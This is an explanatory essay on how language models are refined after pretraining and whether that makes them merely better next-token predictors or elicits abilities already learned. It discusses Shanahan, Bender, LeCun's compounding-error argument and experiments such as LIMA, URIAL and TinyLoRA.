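# Whether refining a large language model changes what it does or only how well it does it

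## What refinement is, and four senses of "what a model does"

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that takes in text and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next piece of a huge body of text and adjust its parameters to improve later predictions slightly. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore refine it with better-chosen text, examples of good answers, and rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Nobody doubts that refinement makes a large practical difference, but people disagree about what kind of difference it makes. Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "what a model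 does".

### How a language model produces text

The model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.02, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

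To turn the list of probabilities into text, a small piece of ordinary software picks one token from it. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often (this is called sampling). It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop, which produces poems, proofs and computer programs, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches the maximum length.

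Training sets the probabilities. As Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, explains, a stretch of text supplies both the questions and the answers: the developer shifts it by one position, so that the target at each place is the token that came next in the original. Five tokens in a row give four predictions. A mask keeps the network from looking ahead. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next, and the loss is the average penalty:

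$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $N$ is the number of predictions. The penalty is 0.693 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.605 if it gave 0.01. The loss over these two predictions is their average, about 2.65. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. In this case the perplexity is about 14, equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

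The formula does not measure truth or usefulness, so when a document repeats a common error, the error counts as the correct prediction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The pretrained model may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such questions often appear in exams. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later training stages, gives another example, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a refined model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

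### The refinements in the order a developer applies them

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of their development, while most companies keep their methods secret. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Refinement begins before training, with the choice of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion web documents. Simple filters for spam, adult content, foreign languages and garbled text cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then scored each document with a quality classifier that had learned from examples of good text, largely questions with answers and chatbot conversations. To set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and saw which did best on test tasks. It ultimately trained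 the final model on its mathematical web pages more than four times on average. These choices change which text the model trains on and how often, but the loss stays exactly as above and every target is still a token copied from existing text.

Mid-training comes next. *OctoThinker* traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training (the training that fits a model for use) that uses more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the model on 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code. The model still predicts the next token of existing text during mid-training, but they deliberately included instructions and worked-out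 reasoning in that text. They call the model "base" after this stage, although strictly a base model has had only pretraining. When an experiment compares a refined model with "its base", the base may therefore already have been trained on many examples of the behaviour under test.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further next-token training on chosen examples of the wanted behaviour, typically a user's request followed by a good reply. Lambert stresses that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining. The main difference is that a mask excludes the request from the loss, so the model learns to produce replies and not to predict what users write. Updates are also typically ten to a hundred times smaller. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, the examples contained long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The target is still a token from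 existing text, but a person or another model wrote that text for the purpose.

With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the target changes. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score $r$, in such a way that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

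$$P(a > b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The score applies to the whole answer, with no reference text specifying each next token. It can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones, which plain imitation can't do.

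Olmo 3 uses a shortcut here called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model. DPO trains on pairs of finished answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with each probability measured against the one the starting model gave. It is a hybrid case because the tokens come from existing text, but the loss compares two answers, and the model is trained to move away from the worse one.

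*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the earlier model just mentioned, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant in which a checking program takes the place of the reward model. Lambert's example is the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out the primes, adds them up and states 77; the program extracts the final number, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1. For computer code the check is a set of tests that the program must pass. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

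$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer the model samples is $y$, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one it started as, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out. $\pi$ stands for policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the actions are tokens and the situation is the text so far.

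*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the simplest form of RLVR, in which every token of an answer receives the same reward. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore receives as much reward as the decisive step, and the wording receives none of its own. The model learns from the contrast between its own successes and failures, so it learns nothing from problems that it always or never solves. Lambert reports that many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts, which is one reason why some researchers regard RLVR as a reweighting of answers the model can already produce.

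Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Its forms differ in who writes the answers and what the student learns to match. In the simplest, the teacher writes answers and the student does ordinary SFT on them, so it is still copying tokens, but from machine-written text. In another, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at each position instead of a single token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student chose. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned this way from nine specialist teachers, by Lambert's account.

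The last two refinements, decoding and the harness, involve no training, so they leave the parameters unchanged and have no training target. Decoding is the rule for turning probabilities into text. A developer can sharpen the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up less often, or sample many answers to a question and return the most common one. The harness is the software around the model. It manages the text the model sees, runs tools such as a calculator or a web search when the model outputs a request for them, and calls the model again with the results.

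In practice, developers vary this order. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 examples taken mostly from the model's own improved output, then reinforcement learning again. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 by applying RLVR directly to the base model, to see what reinforcement learning does without the stages in between.

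### Refinement and scaling

Scaling means using more parameters, data or computation with the method unchanged, for example by doubling the size of the network and training it on twice as much text of the same kind. Throwing out the worst half of the text, or swapping the loss for a reward, counts as refinement.

A widely used estimate, known as Chinchilla, is that a fixed training budget is best used at roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. A small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one, so developers now use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter.

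Pretraining has also taken most of the computation. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's share at over 90 per cent. Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1 used 2.8 million processor-hours for pretraining and 147,000 for reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent as many. But refinement need not always be a minor step. Lambert expects the share of reinforcement learning to keep growing in the strongest models, and he thinks this weakens accounts of post-training that were plausible when it used little computation.

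Scaling and refinement can also overlap. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team let its best reinforcement learning run continue for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1. By the definition above, this is scaling, but the process being scaled is a refinement. A gain from such a run reflects both the reward and the amount of computation, and only a comparison that holds one of them fixed can separate their effects. Similarly, when a model improves because training taught it to write longer chains of thought, part of the gain comes from the extra computation it uses on each answer.

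### Four senses of "what a model does"

Suppose a developer takes a working chatbot and trains it further to solve equations, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The chatbot receives problems such as $3x + 7 = 25$, writes out an answer, and earns a reward when a program confirms that its value of $x$ is correct. The question of whether this training has changed what the chatbot fundamentally does could mean at least four things.

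One sense of "what a model does" is its output procedure. Both before and after the training, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The training changes the probabilities, but the vocabulary and the procedure stay the same, so the answer "x = 6" still comes out one token at a time.

"What a model does" can also mean the goal the developer trained it for, where "goal" means only the quantity that training raises or lowers, not something the network wants. This goal has changed. Pretraining and SFT adjusted the parameters to make text that someone had already written more probable. The new stage adjusts them to make a correct value of $x$ more probable, whatever working leads to it. Training therefore rewards a solution that appears in no textbook if its value is correct, but not an accurate copy of a textbook's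 misprint.

A third meaning is the computation inside the network, the steps by which it gets from the text so far to the next set of probabilities. Training has certainly changed the parameters, but it is harder to tell whether the steps have changed in any interesting way. The network may have learned a new procedure for isolating $x$, or it may already have had one that training merely tied more firmly to requests of this form. Both possibilities are consistent with the same correct answers, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

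The last sense is the set of tasks the chatbot can perform. Suppose it solved 20 equations in 100 before the training and 85 afterwards. For anyone who needs equations solved, that's a different product. It has gained a new ability only if being able to solve equations means solving them dependably. If solving one in five is enough, the chatbot already had the ability and has become more reliable.

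These four can change separately. Adding a calculator to the harness extends the range of tasks without changing the training goal or the parameters. RLHF for a warmer tone changes the training goal but may not add any tasks. Carefully filtering web pages keeps the form of the pretraining loss the same but can change both the computation the network learns and the tasks it can perform.

Claims that seem to contradict each other often concern different senses of "what a model does". CSET writes that models trained with reinforcement learning can't accurately be described as simply predicting the most likely next word, which is a claim about the training goal. Someone who replies that a refined chatbot is still a predictor, because it produces one token after another, is talking about the output procedure. A reader can accept both observations and still not know whether the equation solver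 uses a new method or can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

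## The view that refinement only makes a better predictor

The equation solver still produces one token after another, and some writers think this mostly settles the question. They argue that training has made certain continuations more probable, as all training does, and that a model with better probabilities is a better predictor. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, has stated this view most carefully, though he has since objected to how readers interpreted it.

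### Prediction as an engineering fact

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the network from the product built around it. He argues that prompting the network always amounts to asking it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and "the Shire" is a good answer to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". A reader sees the first as a fact about the world and the second as a fact about a novel, but for the network both are just likely continuations. In Shanahan's view, a network does not know where Burundi is just because it gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". It also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", which involves no knowledge of any fact.

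Shanahan considers it one of the field's surprises that prediction is enough for so many tasks that require intelligence in people. One objection is that a model must be doing more than predicting if it solves a reasoning problem absent from its training text. He replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and finds it noteworthy that prediction is enough. In his account, the model has learned a very complex distribution and does not paste together pieces of old documents. The likely continuation of a well-posed problem in that distribution is an attempt to solve it, and the attempt is sometimes correct because published text contains many problems with correct answers.

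He treats worked examples in a prompt the same way. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck". A prompt that spells out the steps of an argument likewise turns a reasoning problem into a pattern to complete. But unlike a theorem prover, which is built to follow the rules of logic, a model completing such a pattern is not guaranteed to reach true conclusions from true premises.

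### Predicting and parroting

The best-known slogan for this family of views, "stochastic parrots", makes a different claim: that a language model stitches together word forms from its training text according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Emily Bender, a linguist, has kept to this position. In a 2023 talk, Bender described text generation as using software designed to judge which string of words is more plausible to predict the next word instead. Bender (2024) prefers the name "corpus model", because such a model captures the distribution of word forms in a body of text.

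The parrot claim is about meaning, while Shanahan's is about the operation the network performs and takes no stand on meaning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that neither claim obviously implies the other. A mechanism that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do so, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything. One could also accept that reinforcement learning turns a predictor into something else and still deny that the result understands language.

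Only the claim about prediction bears directly on refinement. If a chatbot understands its words, its base model may have understood them already. Refinement may also change what a model does without adding any understanding.

### What each refinement changes on this view

On this view, curation, supervised fine-tuning and distillation change what the network learns to predict, and better training algorithms lower its error. Decoding rules and harnesses do not change the network. Shanahan accepts that a whole system with tools or a camera may warrant richer descriptions than its network does, but he insists that the network is still a sequence predictor.

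Reinforcement learning is the hard case for this view. Shanahan asks how much it complicates his account and answers "not so much", because the result is still a model of human text, only "slightly skewed". His example is an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or a crude insult. If raters then reward political neutrality, the refined model may continue with "a well-known politician". The question put to the network is now slightly different: which words that users and raters would approve of are likely to come next? Shanahan regards such a model as equivalent to a base model trained on a larger dataset, one with enough text by raters and users to outweigh the kind of text they disliked.

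The formula for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supports this reading as long as developers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy that maximises that formula exactly is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^4$, or about 55, and the success rate rises to 93 per cent. An answer that had a probability of zero keeps it. This is a reweighting of the old distribution, though hardly a slight one. It is also an ideal that real training only approaches, and it does not cover models trained without the penalty.

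Shanahan also argues for the equivalence in the other direction. He imagines an astronomical number of raters, with geological amounts of time, rewarding a network that starts by producing random tokens. They would first favour the occasional meaningful fragment, then phrases, then sentences, until the network matched one trained in the usual way. He concludes that what the finished model is matters more than how it was made. This answers the objection that a model trained on rewards can't be a predictor because its training goal was not prediction. But it also weakens his own side's case, because if training history doesn't decide what a model is, having started out in pretraining doesn't make a refined model a predictor.

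The view remains common. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models find causal structure in text, calls next-token prediction the core idea of systems like ChatGPT. When the journalist Kelsey Piper attacked the phrase "just predicts the next word" in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a reader replied that models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The reader added that fine-tuning shifts the predictions but that almost all the information is already in the base model.

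### A theorem about long passages

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that for one type of network, training on single tokens can account for pages of coherent text. They begin with the fact that the probability of a whole document equals the product of its next-token probabilities, so a perfect predictor of tokens is also a perfect generator of documents. But real models are imperfect, and small errors might add up to passages that look nothing like real text.

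To make "look like" precise, they imagine a test, such as a check of grammar or arithmetic, that reads the opening of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, then outputs 1 if it finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones. A developer trains a network to the lowest next-token loss possible at its size, then does the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, then no test up to a chosen size has an advantage of more than $\epsilon$ against the smaller one. If it lowers the loss by more, the developer tries a larger size again. With a probability of at least 0.9, two sizes are enough, and the developer never needs to know what the tests are.

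The proof relies on the fact that any test that can distinguish a model's text from real text can also be used to improve the model. If a test has advantage $\alpha$ on passages of $k$ tokens, making the continuations it flags less probable lowers the average loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. A slightly larger network can incorporate the test, so if its loss is still no lower, there was no such test. For passages of 100 tokens, a test with an advantage of 0.1 guarantees a loss reduction of only 0.000025. A model's loss can therefore be only slightly higher than a better model's even when it has faults that a simple test would find.

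For Shanahan's side, the theorem means that good prediction is enough to produce long coherent passages and even correct derivations. An opponent can reply that a network whose sums pass every modest check must be doing something that amounts to arithmetic, so saying "it only predicts" doesn't rule out any particular internal process. Both are right, because the theorem is about output and they disagree about how to describe the process that produces it.

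The result also has limits that matter for refined models. Cao and Vempala proved it for recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory forward through the text, and they assume that training finds the lowest loss. The size of their network grows moderately with $k$, but their bound on its running time grows exponentially. Most importantly, they measure success by how closely the model's output resembles the training text, and RLVR is meant to move a model away from that text. A test that counted wrong answers could distinguish the refined model's output from the training documents because the output would contain too few mistakes.

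Cao and Vempala also show that writing from left to right can make text harder to produce. Someone composing sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that receives the product first has to factor it, which researchers believe is infeasible for large enough numbers.

### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the price is much higher. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Writing $p = 1 - e$ for the chance that a step succeeds, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

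$$P(\text{correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the chance that every token is right is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. On his slide, he calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("a language model that generates token by token always goes wrong"), reproduces posts in which he accepts that training can reduce the error rate per token, $e$, but says it can't remove the problem.

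On this argument, no amount of fine-tuning removes the flaw. But by the same formula, refinement can help considerably. Cutting $e$ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the length at which the model still succeeds 37 per cent of the time from 100 tokens to 1,000, and each further tenfold cut raises it tenfold again. The model always fails at some length, but the formula alone doesn't show whether that length is a paragraph or many books.

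The larger problem is that the formula assumes every token carries the same independent risk of error and no later token repairs one. LeCun acknowledges the independence assumption on a slide from a New York University seminar, where the formula carries the words "assuming independence of errors" (quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1 per cent risk and the others each carry 0.001 per cent. The chance of a flawless answer is then about 81 per cent, compared with almost zero if every token carried a 1 per cent risk.

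Correction changes the result even more. If a model goes wrong at 1 per cent of steps but, once wrong, gets back on track at 10 per cent of steps, the chance that its answer ends on track levels off at $0.10/(0.01+0.10)$, or about 91 per cent, as the answer gets longer. A model can withdraw an earlier line in a later one, though *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) objects that it can't itself roll back an early error. That objection is true only of the tokens, which stay in the text. Piper describes a correction made with outside help. Claude, Anthropic's model, was modifying a video game for her when the game crashed, and Claude read the error message in a screenshot and fixed the fault. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant makes the related point that writing out more steps in a chain of thought can make the final answer more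 likely to be right, whereas the formula implies it would be less likely.

Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier mistakes stay in the context and raise the risk of later ones. The failure rate at step $t$ is then roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the rate without earlier mistakes and $c$ measures their influence. If $\bar q$ is 1 per cent and $c$ is 0.02, the rate reaches about 7 per cent by step 100. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the compounding argument more formally, but assumes that later tokens never undo an error, which is the point in dispute. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says that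 the algebra is fine and that the assumptions are an empirical matter, which seems right.

LeCun's complaint about chatbots is that they predict tokens. He has never objected to prediction itself, so for him, calling a chatbot a predictor is not a criticism. In April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he called for "world models", which take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict the state that follows. A machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He wants these systems to learn from images, video and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. The talk summary *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI* reports that he also thinks text carries less raw data than the senses and that fine-tuning needs too many examples.

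### The redescription fallacy

Even if Shanahan is right about the operation, it doesn't follow that a refined model *only* predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this inference the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding from a true low-level description of a system that a higher-level description is false.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if a lower-level description always ruled out a higher-level one, a language model would not even predict tokens. It would only crunch numbers, and nobody is tempted to settle for that description. They also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model is good on pitchers and poor on whisking eggs. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported, the physicist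 Adam Brown made a similar comparison with evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring can produce great complexity.

Shanahan largely accepts this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he never meant "just" or "really" as metaphysical claims, and that he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" prediction, not "reduced to" it. He is concerned with when a word like "belief" is appropriate, and he finds it more appropriate as a system gains images, tools and a body. His claim in the original paper that the network's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth is harder to defend, because he reached it without examining those mechanisms. Replying to that paper in *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that networks come to represent the grammatical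 structure of sentences without being explicitly trained to do so.

Defenders of the predictor view do best to treat "only" as a starting assumption rather than something they have proved. Showing that a richer description is possible does not show that it is true. Comparative psychologists follow a rule called Morgan's Canon, explaining an animal's behaviour by simple processes until evidence forces them to something more complex. Millière and Buckner start from the simple assumption that a language model merely looks up stored answers, then argue that the evidence refutes it. Someone who doubts that refinement makes a new kind of system can start from a less crude assumption, that the refined model is the base model with shifted probabilities, and keep it until evidence shows otherwise.

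The claim is then only that refinement doesn't change whether a model reasons, plans or understands. It leaves open whether the base model does any of these things. The objection that the claim merely redescribes the model doesn't apply, because the claim allows whatever higher-level description turns out to fit, as long as it is applied to both the base and refined models.

### What would count against the view

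If the view is only about how a model produces output, it is consistent with any behavior. Even a machine that answered every question perfectly would satisfy it, as long as it produced its answers one token at a time. Piper asks how a system that can only produce the likeliest token can also write deliberately surprising text when told to. Shanahan's account can accommodate this, since surprising text is likely to follow a request for it. But an account that fits any behavior explains very little, so only more specific claims are worth testing.

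If reinforcement learning is equivalent to training on more text, next-token training on suitable text should reproduce its results. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on the reinforcement-trained model's answers, then comparing the copy with the reinforcement-trained model on unfamiliar problems. If the copy still did worse however much of this text it was trained on, that would count against Shanahan. A match would be weaker evidence in his favour, because the text might exist only because reinforcement learning produced a model able to write it.

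Whether a refined model is only "slightly skewed" can also be measured. If it is, its probabilities should closely match the base model's at most positions in a text, and the base model should produce the refined model's correct answers if given enough attempts. Researchers looking inside the refined network should find mostly the base model's computations, used in different proportions, and few new ones.

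Logic provides another test, because the validity of an inference does not depend on what its words mean. In Shanahan's example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A theorem prover handles this as easily as the inference that Socrates is mortal. A system that completes familiar patterns should do worse as the wording becomes stranger. More generally, if refinement only makes a better predictor, a refined model should still make the kinds of errors that come from predicting text, even on tasks where word frequency is irrelevant.

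LeCun's argument leads to the clearest prediction. If every token has the same independent chance of introducing an error that can't be repaired, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as length increases. Refinement can make the line less steep but cannot bend it. If models recover from errors, the curve should flatten at greater lengths, and if errors cause more errors, it should get steeper. Miranda proposes the same kind of comparison for systems that work with a checking program. Under this test, if a statistical model with recoverable errors fits the data better than $(1-e)^n$, LeCun's argument does not describe those systems, even though its algebra is correct.

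## The view that refinement brings out what pretraining already taught

One explanation for the equation solver's improvement is that the base model had already learned to solve equations from the textbooks and worked answers in its training text, and that the extra training taught it to do so whenever someone asks. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably show an ability it already has.

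On this view, as on Shanahan's, refinement adds little, but the base model already has far more knowledge and ability than he would grant. Shanahan would not say that a network knows where Burundi is just because it correctly completes a sentence about the country's location. Supporters of the elicitation view think that pretraining gives a network facts, arithmetic, translation and some ability to reason. They think a base model looks poor at these things mainly because its training never favoured answering an exam question over adding another one.

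### The older evidence

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, or turning a base model into a useful assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

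To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model refined with human feedback, in 65 per cent. It also did better than a copy of LLaMa 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

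A smaller experiment in the same paper may be better evidence. None of the 1,000 examples contained a conversation, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model, which failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network to converse from nothing, so the model probably already had most of what it needed.

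They also noticed that as fine-tuning went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while its own answers, as graded by ChatGPT, got better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refinement makes a better predictor, at least if "better" means a lower loss on text that people wrote, but it is consistent with elicitation.

If pretraining already taught the abilities, a developer might not need to train the model any further. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first checked how often a refined model and its base disagree. They had Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 requests. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top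 three in 92.2 per cent. The models disagreed mostly on words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and tended to agree on names and facts.

The URIAL prompt consists of a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. Researchers put it in front of every request to base models that had not been fine-tuned, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, safety and other qualities. Mistral 7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, ahead of the official fine-tuned version at 4.44. The smallest Llama 2 rose from 2.90 with a bare template to 4.33, just short of its chat version's 4.47. The prompt changes no parameters, so the ability the models showed must have come from the base networks or from the prompt.

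The agreement between the two models is less impressive than it sounds. In a 200-token answer, 7.8 per cent is about 16 places where the chat model picks a token that the base model would rarely choose, and any of them can change the rest of the answer. The base model also predicted each token with the chat model's answer up to that point as context. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and agents that interact with their surroundings may still need training.

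The third line of evidence comes from changing very few parameters. A common method called LoRA leaves the network's own parameters alone and trains small additions to them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) compares LoRA settings that train between 2.5 million and 81 million numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer with a method called TinyLoRA. It creates a set of fixed random changes to the network and trains only a handful of numbers that set how strongly to apply each one. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, Qwen2.5 reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is the score after training, so how much the training improved it depends on how well the model did before.

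Only reinforcement learning worked with such small updates. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match it, probably because it trains the model to reproduce the wording of the examples, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however they are worded.

### A definition in bits

A thousand examples, a page of prompt and 13 numbers all seem small, but they are measured in different units. The hypothesis also didn't define "knowledge" or how good a model must be to count as having an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to fix both problems by asking how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task.

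They define a task as a range of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then define the task's complexity at a given score, say 90 per cent, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. A program for word problems would presumably be very long, because it has to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic.

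Then they let the program use a language model's parameters without counting them towards its length. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $T$ for the task and $\delta$ for the target score, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the model. The drop from the complexity without the model to the complexity with it is the amount of information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

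No method can calculate the shortest length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs in Python and measured their lengths. Some programs put instructions or examples in front of the question, as URIAL does. Some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Others contain a ready-made set of small parameter changes.

They measured the size of prompts and training examples by compressing them with the model itself. A token to which the model gives a probability of $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the pretraining loss in different units. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length, and most of the length comes from text to which the model gives a low probability.

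They tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and the two sizes of Olmo 3. They made the main measurements on versions saved before mid-training, so these were base models in the strict sense.

### How short the programs are

Before any changes, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. Most of the program is ordinary Python code for running the model. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompting program, as the best programs of this length usually were, the prompt itself took only about 650 bits. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

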